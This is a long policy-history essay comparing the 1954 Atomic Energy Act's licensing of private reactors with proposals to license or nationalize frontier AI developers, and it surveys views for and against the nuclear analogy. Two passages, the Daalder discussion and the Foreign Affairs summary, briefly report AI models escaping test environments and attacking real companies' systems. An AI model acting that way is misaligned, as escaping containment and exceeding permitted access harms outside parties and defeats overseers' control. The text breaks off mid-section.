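# From Government Atomic Monopoly to Licensed Private Reactors: The 1954 Atomic Energy Act and the Licensing of Frontier AI

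## The state monopoly of 1946 and the license system of 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first opened nuclear power in the United States to private companies, provided they held a federal license. Atomic technology had been a federal monopoly for the previous eight years. The change came during the Cold War, and the government paid for much of it by subsidizing research, waiving charges for fuel and, from 1957, promising to pay part of the claims from a reactor accident. People debating the licensing of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use this history as a precedent, but they disagree about what it is a precedent for.

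### What the 1946 Act forbade

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, and the heat can make steam to drive a turbine. The same process turns some of the uranium into plutonium, a bomb material. This overlap between power and weapons production explains most of the law Congress wrote in the year after Hiroshima.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (the McMahon Act, after Senator Brien McMahon; below, the 1946 Act) made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the owner of all facilities that produced fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It was unlawful for anyone else to own such a facility, except for research equipment too small to make enough material for a weapon within a reasonable time.

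The 1946 Act contained a licensing section, but nothing commercial came of it. When a civilian use of atomic energy had become practical, the AEC was to report this to the President, who would send the report to Congress. After Congress had then been in session for 90 days, the AEC could issue licenses. But outside a narrow allowance for research, no license could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a byproduct. A reactor that runs on natural or lightly enriched uranium inevitably makes plutonium, so this restriction ruled out the obvious kind of private power plant.

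The 1946 Act also gave the government ownership of the fissionable material itself. The AEC could lend it to researchers and hospitals in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to compensate anyone whose material it took over. Private miners could still dig uranium ore, but they needed a license to sell it.

The patent rules made the same distinction between weapons and everything else. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked those already granted. Inventors could still patent civilian uses of atomic energy, but the AEC could declare such a patent "affected with the public interest", which allowed every licensee in the field to use the invention by paying a royalty.

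The 1946 Act tightly controlled information through a category called restricted data, which covered weapons, the production of fissionable material, and its use to generate power. Reactor design was therefore secret unless the AEC chose to release it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to check people's character and loyalty before they could see restricted data under an AEC contract or license, and anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

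Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, attribute the wide acceptance of these controls to the Manhattan Project and the start of the Cold War. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, had left behind an industry built for weapons and run in secret. The Cold War made the government determined to keep its lead in weapons until a system of international control was in place. In 1946, Congress fought mostly over whether soldiers or civilians would run the new agency. Public ownership was much less contentious, and some of its champions were conservatives who had spent their careers resisting big government. Congress acknowledged in the 1946 Act that nobody could yet determine the social and economic effects of civilian atomic energy, and that the law would need revision.

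Private firms still did much of the work. The AEC kept the Manhattan Project's contractor system, under which Union Carbide ran the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Mazuzan and Walker point out that contracting was the one practical way for parts of industry to learn about the technology while the law barred them from owning it. The later private industry drew on people trained under the monopoly.

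### The AEC and the Joint Committee

The AEC was one of two institutions that governed the monopoly, and both lasted longer than the monopoly did. The President appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and a general manager ran daily operations. Its main task was to produce fissionable material and weapons, and civilian uses came second.

The AEC's counterpart in Congress was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. The 1946 Act sent every bill on atomic energy to this committee, gave it power to summon witnesses and documents, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". According to Mazuzan and Walker, it was the only joint committee of Congress with authority to receive proposed legislation and recommend it to both chambers. They suspect that legislators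 wanted such a committee because they knew how much power they were giving the executive branch. While most AEC work remained secret, Congress could monitor it mainly through the committee.

The AEC thus held the executive powers. It owned the plants and, after 1954, issued licenses and wrote safety rules. The Joint Committee had none of these powers, but it wrote the statute under which the AEC worked, advised the Senate on nominees, and had a right to advance notice of certain decisions. For example, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (below, the 1954 Act) required the AEC to submit its decision to the committee and wait thirty days before adding a substance to the list of controlled nuclear materials, unless the committee waived the delay.

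### Why Congress reversed itself

For several years the AEC treated civilian power as a distant prospect. Uranium was scarce, and the armed forces had priority. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, and President Harry Truman's decision of January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb made civilian reactors even less urgent. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, resigned that February. In June he complained in the magazine *Collier's* that no Soviet industry belonged more completely to the state than the atomic industry did in America.

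Companies had begun to press as well, and their first serious offers of private nuclear power depended on a military customer. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company proposed that his firm build and run reactors at its own expense to make both electricity and plutonium. Mazuzan and Walker explain that Monsanto would gain access to secret data and offset its expected loss on the electricity by selling plutonium to the government. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical made a similar joint proposal that fall.

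The AEC answered in January 1951 with an Industrial Participation Program. It gave security clearances to technical staff from interested companies, let them survey existing reactor data, and asked each group to report whether its reactor concept was feasible. The program did not give companies the right to build anything. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago soon joined, as did a team from the Bechtel Corporation and Pacific Gas and Electric, and the AEC announced a second round in 1952. Most groups, like Monsanto, designed their plants around selling plutonium.

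The studies cost the AEC $344,000 and the companies $4.9 million, according to the economist Tybout's *The Public Investment in Atomic Power Development*. The companies' spending is good evidence that industry was interested in reactors, but weak evidence that it was ready to pay for them. Tybout estimates that the AEC had spent between $155 million and $252 million on civilian reactor development by June 1955, depending on how one divides the costs shared with military work.

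Meanwhile the legal and technical barriers were easing slightly. In October 1951 Congress passed *Public Law 235*, which amended the 1946 Act to allow certain restricted data to be shared with other nations. That December, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho drew a token amount of electricity from an experimental reactor. In 1953 the AEC, under chairman Gordon Dean, recommended changing the law. Time reported that the AEC wanted to let private companies own reactors and qualified companies buy fissionable material.

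The Joint Committee opened public hearings in June 1953 and heard from 46 companies, organizations and government agencies over about a month. Dean's policy statement was a compromise. Mazuzan and Walker report that AEC staff had proposed government development with private assistance in early drafts, while advisers to the new President, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted private development with government assistance. Dean proposed that both sides take part and left open how much each would pay. The hearings showed that industry would not bear the full cost.

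The plant the AEC was then negotiating at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, shows how much private involvement the existing law allowed. The AEC would own the reactor, because nobody else legally could. The Duquesne Light Company would own the turbine and generating equipment, run the plant and buy the steam from the government.

A presidential commission had warned in 1952 that fossil fuel shortages might become serious as early as 1975, which gave the United States at least two decades to prepare. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, argue that foreign policy made commercial nuclear power urgent, and that the Cold War calculations that had closed the technology to commerce in 1946 now led officials to open it. Britain was making progress with civilian reactors, but officials worried more that the Soviet Union might get ahead, because other countries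 needed new sources of energy sooner than the United States did. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in October 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of power would drift toward the Soviet Union if it won.

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. On 8 December, Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He described the danger of nuclear war and proposed an international agency that would receive fissionable material from the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful uses. Mazuzan and Walker write that the speech was partly propaganda, but they also credit Eisenhower with a sincere wish to put the technology to better use. He acknowledged in private that the plan would favor the United States, which had the larger stockpile of weapons.

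By 1954 the country also had enough uranium to meet its military needs and promote civilian uses, according to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983). On 17 February 1954 Eisenhower asked Congress to rewrite the law. The evidence suggests that rivalry and prestige determined the timing. Utilities wanted access to the technology, but they were not pressing to build reactors at their own risk, and nobody needed the electricity yet.

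### What the 1954 Act allowed

The AEC sent the Joint Committee two draft bills that February. The committee's chairman, Representative Sterling Cole, refused to introduce them because they gave the President too much unrestricted authority. He and a few colleagues wrote a single bill of their own. The committee's counsel, George Norris, took its licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, a law written for telephones and radio.

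The 1954 Act made it unlawful to build, own or operate a reactor without an AEC license, with exceptions for the government's own military and contract work. It set up two routes to a license. Section 104 covered medical use, research, and projects meant to demonstrate that a type of reactor had practical value for industry. For these licenses, Congress told the AEC to impose the minimum regulation that its duties to security and public safety would permit. Section 103 covered commercial plants and applied only after the AEC had found in writing that a type of reactor had been developed far enough to have practical value.

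A commercial license under section 103 had stricter terms. The applicant had to be able to meet the AEC's safety standards and agree to give the AEC technical data it needed for security or safety. The license could last up to forty years and could not be exclusive. Before granting one, the AEC generally had to ask the Attorney General whether it would conflict with the antitrust laws. Neither type of license was open to companies under foreign ownership or control. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the 1954 Act let the AEC suspend licenses, take back nuclear material and run the plants itself, with compensation for damage.

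The AEC approved reactors in two steps. It first issued a construction permit if it accepted the safety analysis for the proposed plant. Once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, the owner received an operating license and could load fuel. Walker and Wellock write that this order appealed to an agency in a hurry because construction could begin while safety questions remained open.

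The 1954 Act allowed private ownership of reactors but not of their fuel. Plutonium and enriched uranium, now called special nuclear material, remained government property at all times, and licensees could only possess and use them, for a charge. The AEC had argued that it made little sense for the government to own the fuel when private companies owned the reactors, and most of industry agreed. Mazuzan and Walker report that the Joint Committee insisted on government ownership because it believed Congress would never allow private ownership of enough material to make weapons. The license terms also required users to hold the government harmless from any damage the fuel caused, but three years later the government was promising to pay claims on the industry's behalf.

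The 1954 Act kept the category of restricted data, which still covered the use of nuclear material to produce energy. But it now directed the AEC to pursue declassification and spread technical information to aid industrial as well as scientific progress. It also let the AEC cooperate with other nations under formal agreements. Buck lists greater access to technical data, liberal licensing and the right to own reactors as the conditions that made private development possible.

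The Joint Committee's first draft dropped the special patent rules of 1946 without replacing them. Lewis Strauss, who had become AEC chairman in July 1953, objected, with Eisenhower's support, that a few firms had gained a long lead through government contracts and might use their patents to shut out other firms. The AEC won on this point, and the final law kept compulsory licensing for five years so that newcomers could use the patented inventions.

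Under the 1954 Act, the AEC continued to make weapons, but it also had to encourage "widespread participation" in civilian atomic energy and protect the public from that industry's dangers. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not reconcile these functions, though hardly anyone in 1954 foresaw the difficulty. Congress repeated the phrase about the health and safety of the public throughout the licensing sections but never defined it. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the subject in the legislative history. The committee reports expressed confidence that wider participation need not bring new hazards, and Congress left the AEC to set the standards.

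Some legislators objected that the bill would hand atomic power to private monopolies, and the debate lasted through the summer. Eisenhower signed the bill on 30 August 1954.

### Chronology, 1946–1975

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the 1946 Act. |
| 1 January 1947 | The AEC takes over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories. |
| September 1949 | The United States detects the first Soviet atomic test. |
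| January 1951 | The AEC announces its program of industry study teams. |
| 20 December 1951 | An experimental reactor in Idaho produces electricity. |
| June 1953 | The Joint Committee opens hearings on private atomic power. |
| 8 December 1953 | Eisenhower gives the Atoms for Peace speech. |
| 30 August 1954 | Eisenhower signs the 1954 Act. |
| January 1955 | The AEC offers subsidies for privately built demonstration reactors. |
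| 1957 | Congress passes the Price-Anderson Act, which promises public money for accident claims above private insurance. |
| 1964 | Congress permits private ownership of special nuclear material. |
| 11 October 1974 | President Gerald Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolishes the AEC. |
| January 1975 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes over the AEC's regulatory work. |

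### Licensing and the frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, unlike disclosure, audits and voluntary testing, which do not by themselves require permission in advance. In 1954, a license let a company enter a field that the government owned. Frontier developers built their models with private money and already own them, so a license would be a new limit on work they are free to do now. Licensing or government ownership of frontier AI would therefore shift control from private companies toward the state, the opposite of the change made in 1954.

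## Four views of what the nuclear precedent means for frontier AI

Despite this difference, executives, officials and writers use nuclear history as a guide to governing frontier AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted. People who take up the comparison draw four conclusions from it, and a few hold two at once. Some treat the 1954 Act as a model for licensing private developers. Others cite the AEC of 1946 and want a public body to own or direct part of the technology. Critics of state control point to the same AEC as a warning. Critics of the analogy think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for the history to serve as a template.

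### The 1954 Act as a model

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defend the 1954 system. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), an article for The National Interest, they argue that a country facing both a powerful rival and a disruptive technology needs "a centralized, clear regulatory environment" that encourages commercial development. They begin with Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, in which he warned that the Soviet Union had ended the American atomic monopoly. In their account, American leadership depended on commercial development, so Congress let companies into the nuclear industry and put them under a single federal regulator. They credit this framework with helping the country innovate and lead in civilian and military uses for generations, and with keeping the technology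 safe and secure.

The 1954 Act opened the nuclear industry to private companies, but licensing alone does not explain what followed. The AEC also made nuclear weapons, owned the fuel and paid for much of the research, and Congress let it define safety for itself. A government that adopted only licensing for frontier AI would copy a small part of the 1954 system.

Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, makes a case for the 1954 Act that depends less on rivalry with another country. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, he points to the internet, which developed as an open system without built-in security. Adding security later has been difficult and expensive. He wants Congress to pass a comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI before the same thing happens with AI. He also thinks stable rules would make it easier for companies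 to invest. The 1954 Act, as amended, still provides such a framework for atomic energy.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes in more detail how reporting rules could grow into licensing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) begins with a rule that developers notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computing power. Several governments have used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which only a few companies can reach. Developers would later have to submit a risk assessment, similar to the safety case that a nuclear plant operator must make. Eventually a regulator would have to approve such training runs in advance. The regulator could also decide, after independent tests, whether the company may release the finished model.

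Belfield's two approvals resemble the construction permit and operating license of the 1954 Act. However, an unfinished reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident, while a trained model can have dangerous capabilities before its release, and Belfield warns that someone could steal it. Safety would therefore depend more on the approval before training than it did on the construction permit.

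*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) adapts other parts of nuclear oversight. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities, and would require stronger safeguards at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of nuclear plants and large financial institutions. Each developer now decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection they need.

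Other supporters of licensing start from the limits of compensation. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, calls for licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale some developers describe, so the author concludes that a public authority must be able to stop the activity beforehand.

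### Public ownership or direction

Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, drew a more radical lesson from the AEC. In *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 Politico essay, he wrote that the United States needed "to nationalize key parts of AI". He proposed a Humane AI Commission to take control of the most advanced models, which he called the "nuclear reactors" of AI.

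Jennings based his argument partly on an episode in his laboratory in 2014. His team was training a system called NeuralEye to match different photographs of the same person. A colleague gave it a photograph of his young son, who was not in its set of 14,000 faces. The system ranked the colleague's face as the third closest match, although Jennings could see no resemblance between father and son. He had full access to the code and data but could not explain the result, and neither could the engineer who had written the algorithm. He concluded that disclosure rules would not make such systems understandable. He also doubted that Congress could write safeguards for machines that kept surprising the people who built them.

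Jennings argued against the alternatives. A pause in development would mainly benefit China. Leaving the most powerful systems to the market would be like Truman "entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse", a company that built reactors. Ordinary regulation would be too slow for runaway AI, and many forms of it would burden small companies. He also thought the public had a claim on the technology because taxpayers had funded seven decades of the underlying research.

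His commission would not have needed to do all the work itself. *To whom does the world belong* (2024), an essay copied on Roland Tanglao's blog, explains the comparison with the AEC, which owned the core of nuclear technology and outsourced most of the operations. Union Carbide and General Electric, for example, ran government plants as contractors. The essay also records an objection from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who fears what nationalization would mean under leaders such as Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Jennings wanted his commission to be as apolitical as possible, but the President appointed the AEC's members and would presumably appoint the new commission's too.

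By June 2026 Jennings had moved toward licensing. Ufberg reports in the Fast Company article *What AI nationalization could really look like* that Jennings now wants a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Companies would still build, own and sell their models, but experts would review the most powerful ones before release. In 2023 Jennings had criticized FDA-style approval because it would make AI harder for small companies to use. His current proposal is closer to the 1954 Act than to the monopoly of 1946.

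In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues for stronger public control of AI. He wrote it in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked real companies' systems. Daalder points out that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. He finds it inconsistent to leave AI almost unregulated when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the most powerful systems to weaponizable nuclear material.

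The strength of Daalder's comparison depends on which part of nuclear technology a frontier model resembles. Jennings compared advanced models to reactors, which the 1954 Act allowed companies to own under license. Amodei's comparison, taken literally, would treat models as fuel, which companies could not own until 1964.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. That had not happened when they wrote in August 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue had approached $47 billion in May, and the company was on pace for its first profitable quarter, though Fortune (2026) called its profitability fragile.

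Public ownership could also cover only part of the industry. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes publicly owned and operated layers of AI technology, such as cloud infrastructure, together with utility-style regulation of private companies. It responds to the common claim that any restraint on the leading companies would hand victory to China. Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.

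### The AEC as a warning

In 2023, James Erwin of the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform replied to the proposals for nationalization in an opinion article for The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He argued that the AEC had failed at both innovation and safety. The government put weapons ahead of electricity. Its bomb tests made islands near Bikini Atoll uninhabitable, and Erwin says it lied about tests near Las Vegas. By the 1970s the AEC's environmental record had discredited nuclear energy, and the public backlash outlasted the agency. The United States has closed more nuclear plants than it has opened since 1990, and Erwin sees overregulation as a continuing problem.

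Erwin finds a similar pattern in ARPANET, the military computer network from which the internet developed. The Defense Department limited membership to its contractors, which he estimates delayed the internet by as much as 17 years. The example supports his complaint about restricted access but is weaker evidence against public development, since the Defense Department paid for the network.

Erwin is right that the AEC put weapons first. He has much less support for his suggestion that peaceful development could have brought the cost of electricity close to zero. Most of the early industry study teams counted on plutonium sales, which suggests they did not expect electricity sales alone to sustain them.

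Erwin's criticism also covers two different systems. The law stopped requiring state ownership of reactors in 1954, whereas the overregulation he describes fell mainly on privately owned plants. If licensing made those plants too expensive, that would count against the 1954 model as well as nationalization. He does not estimate how much regulation added to the cost of a plant. The White House nevertheless acted on the complaint that licensing was too slow. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* records that a 2025 executive order required the NRC to set shorter timelines.

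A more recent argument against state control concerns regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. President Jimmy Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to address the board's problems in the late 1970s. Kahn found capture so entrenched that he thought only abolishing the board would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to do so. The institute sees the same problem in communications, where the government owned the airwaves, and regulators and companies together centralized control.

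The communications example is relevant to nuclear history because the 1954 Act borrowed its licensing provisions from communications law. This shared origin does not prove that the nuclear regulator was captured, but it means that supporters of the 1954 model need to explain how an AI license would avoid protecting established companies, a risk that Ufberg also raises.

Some critics reject even a public competitor to the private companies. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) responds to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a "public option", an AI model developed by the government. The AEC is a poor precedent for this dispute because the 1946 Act barred almost everyone else from owning a reactor, whereas users of a public AI model could still choose a private one.

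### Objections to the analogy

Poneman wants a law modeled on the 1954 Act, but he thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project breaks down quickly. Private companies hold most of the intellectual property in AI and make most of the investment, so he considers it too late for governments to monopolize the technology.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, written for a research center at RWTH Aachen University, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich of the University of Vienna examines this and another common objection. She notes that states largely controlled dangerous nuclear technologies when the international nuclear order took shape in the 1950s. Industry plays a much larger role in AI. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown what nuclear weapons could do, and no comparable event has demonstrated an existential threat from AI.

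The third common objection is that AI has no equivalent of uranium. *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, Minval Politika's Russian translation of a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, argues that governments can track nuclear materials much more easily than the components of AI, and that AI has uses in almost every part of the economy. It also argues that the recent escapes of AI models from test environments are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure, because they have not caused large-scale damage and remain remote from most people's lives.

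AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a broader point about AI's many uses and calls policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed. A license for every use of AI would have little in common with a license for a reactor. But the objection has less force against Belfield's proposal, which would cover only the few companies that train the largest models.

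Belfield also disputes the claim that AI lacks a scarce input. Training a frontier model requires huge numbers of advanced chips, and only one to three companies operate at many steps of the chip supply chain. By comparison, he counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the international control list for civilian nuclear goods with military uses. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could undermine control through chips. Chips are also harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them. Controlling chips could therefore help a government decide who trains a frontier model, but would be much less effective once the weights had leaked.

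Röhrlich thinks critics can also oversimplify the nuclear past. She rejects the story that Hiroshima alone persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. Governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which the technology itself did not clearly fix, and they often disagreed about it. The undefined safety standard in the 1954 Act fits her account. Röhrlich warns against simple analogies but considers the history useful for understanding how governments regulate under uncertainty.

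In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons examines what happens when policymakers take the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons too literally. She finds the comparison useful for drawing attention to the power of a few individuals, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model. But a released model causes harm later, through the many people who may misuse it, rather than directly as a launch does. Nuclear weapons offer no parallel for the public release of a general-purpose capability. She also worries that calls for a new Manhattan Project frame AI as a race when the government needs time to address the dangers.

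Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that regulation would not meaningfully solve AI's safety problems, because nuclear accidents happened even though state development made regulation simpler. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the number of accidents under regulation cannot show how many there would have been without it.

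### A review of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, is the widest survey of how scholars use the comparison. It covers 43 works. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web by keyword, then followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that focused mainly on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that made no recommendations for AI or that mentioned the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

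Hatz sorted the works into four groups: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is relatively new and, in her judgment, quite optimistic. Works in this group recommend independent oversight with technical expertise, incident reporting, and rules requiring developers to show that their risks fall below a set threshold. They also study nuclear liability law, including limits on liability and government indemnity. The international works are more cautious, especially about an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs.

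The writers in Hatz's sample recognize most of the differences that critics of the analogy emphasize, including that AI is software, that it is progressing quickly and that private industry leads its development. Her main finding is that the comparison can still be useful, for three reasons. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing competition between powerful states. It offers examples of failure, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

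This finding supports only part of the case against the analogy. Hatz agrees that governments cannot simply transfer nuclear institutions to AI, but she denies that the differences make the comparison worthless. Her method somewhat favors that conclusion because she selected works by scholars who already thought nuclear history had lessons for AI. The review also describes scholars' arguments without testing their historical claims. None of its four groups deals specifically with the transfer of reactors from public to private ownership, the part of the history most relevant to licensing frontier developers.

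Much of the criticism, too, concerns weapons and international agreements. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. If they are right, the domestic history deserves more attention than the debate has given it.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

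The lesson of the nuclear precedent depends heavily on whether private companies would have built nuclear power plants without government help. Erwin assumes that civilian nuclear power would have done better if the government had left it to the market. De La Bruyère and Picarsic could accept that companies needed help, but their model would then have to include subsidies as well as licensing. The answer also affects what a government can demand of AI developers now. A government can attach conditions when it pays companies to enter a field, but frontier AI developers have already entered theirs with private capital.

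Supporters of the 1954 model also need to know whether the government's indemnity for accident claims made reactors less safe. A company that does not expect to pay for the worst accidents may take less care to prevent them. If strict licensing offset this effect, governments could offer AI developers similar protection at less risk. Otherwise, the financial backstops that some advocates want for AI could make accidents more likely.

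The AEC's record can help show whether an agency can promote a technology and regulate it at the same time. The conflict between these roles would be sharper for a commission like the one Jennings first proposed, because it would judge the safety of systems it controlled. Creating a separate regulator may not remove the conflict. The AI Now Institute objects that executive orders in 2025 put the NRC's rulemaking under White House oversight and directed the agency to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits. The institute argues that both departments have incentives to speed up AI adoption, which needs electricity.

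Another uncertainty is how much of the AEC's power over companies came from owning their fuel. If the fuel mattered more than the license, an AI regulator without control over chips would be much weaker than the AEC was. Belfield would address this by giving access to large concentrations of advanced chips only to companies that follow the rules.

Nuclear history gives the least guidance on whether the government can take control of a technology that private companies already own. Jennings admitted in 2023 that taking the leading models from their owners would be "monumental" and painful. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Ufberg that buying the companies was implausible because they had become so expensive and the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. The closest nuclear examples are the weapons patents and fissionable material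 that the government took over under the 1946 Act. Those holdings were tiny compared with Anthropic, which was preparing in October 2026 to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion.

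## Who should build power reactors: the fight over public and private ownership

Nuclear history offers more evidence on who should build a new technology. Between 1953 and 1957, Americans argued over whether the government or private companies should build power reactors, much as supporters of government-built AI models and supporters of licensed private developers disagree now. The reactor dispute grew out of an older fight over electricity.

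Public power means electricity from federal, municipal or cooperative bodies rather than private, investor-owned utilities. Its share of American generating capacity rose from 4 or 5 percent in 1932 to nearly 20 percent in 1954, while the private utilities' share fell from 75 to about 65 percent. Herbert Marks, in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development*, traces much of this growth to federal dams. Marks had been a lawyer for the AEC and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that generates and sells electricity.

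The laws on federal dams usually gave public bodies and cooperatives first claim on the electricity, a rule called preference. The government could build its own transmission lines to deliver the electricity or pay private utilities to carry it. Federal electricity was cheaper than private power, so many towns set up their own systems. In the TVA's region, towns planned distribution networks that would compete with private companies, and the companies had to sell to the towns. Utilities therefore had good reason to fear that federal reactors, like the dams, would help public systems displace them.

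### The case for government construction

Advocates of public power compared uranium with the falling water at government dams, since the government also owned all the country's fissionable material. Taxpayers had paid for the research, so they called atomic energy a national resource that Congress should not "give away" to private companies. Tybout's spending figures support their point about who paid, since the AEC had spent far more on civilian reactors than the companies had on their early studies.

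They also feared private monopoly. Utilities and manufacturers had studied the AEC's reactor data since 1951, but no public power agency did so until late 1953. Marks does not know whether the public agencies lacked initiative or money, or whether the AEC gave them a poor welcome. Whatever the reason, private companies knew more about reactors than public agencies did when Congress began to rewrite the law. Some advocates of public power also wanted federal plants as a "yardstick", so that the public could compare private electricity prices with the government's.

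At first these groups asked Congress to delay. They argued that the technology was immature and that nobody had thought through the economic and social questions, so the government should continue its research before letting companies in. Representatives Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, both Democrats on the Joint Committee, took a similar position in a separate report on the 1954 bill.

Holifield also made an argument about speed, warning that the Soviet Union would gain an "enormous psychological advantage" if it put atomic energy to civilian use first. Senators Albert Gore and Clinton Anderson later pressed for a larger federal building program, as did Thomas Murray, the AEC commissioner who spoke of a nuclear power race. Mazuzan and Walker describe Murray as a wealthy industrialist with more than two hundred patents, who thought America had a moral duty to develop nuclear technology and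 so prove capitalism superior.

### The case for private construction

Eisenhower told Congress in February 1954 that private companies would develop nuclear power more efficiently, make more progress and cost taxpayers less. Lewis Strauss, his AEC chairman, argued that competitive nuclear power would come soonest if industry built and ran full-scale plants. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, told the Joint Committee that companies were ready to spend their own money and that industry's normal function was to find economical ways to exploit a natural resource.

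Other industry witnesses were less confident. Alfred Iddles of Babcock and Wilcox, a maker of heavy industrial equipment, said private enterprise would take part only if the terms attracted investors. He thought the draft bill's licensing rules and government ownership of fuel would discourage investors. Most witnesses at the 1953 hearings had also said reactor development needed government help. The private side was therefore asking for public money as well as private ownership, which weakened its claim that industry would develop the technology at its own expense.

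The private side also objected to public power itself. A federal reactor that sold electricity could supply new municipal systems and take customers from private utilities. According to Marks, the Eisenhower administration said it would leave the choice between public and private power to local communities and openly opposed only the expansion of federal activities.

Both sides claimed their approach would be faster, but they measured progress differently. Holifield and Gore wanted working plants as soon as possible, partly for their effect on other countries. Strauss wanted plants whose electricity could compete with coal on price. By spending enough money, a government could get working plants quickly and still not make their electricity competitive.

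### Dixon-Yates and the filibuster of 1954

The argument over reactors became tied to a power contract that involved no reactor. The AEC's uranium enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity, and the TVA supplied much of it. Marks attributes most of the rise in public power's market share between 1950 and 1954 to the TVA's sales for defense, especially those to AEC plants in Tennessee and Kentucky. The TVA would have to build more generating stations if its other customers also needed more electricity.

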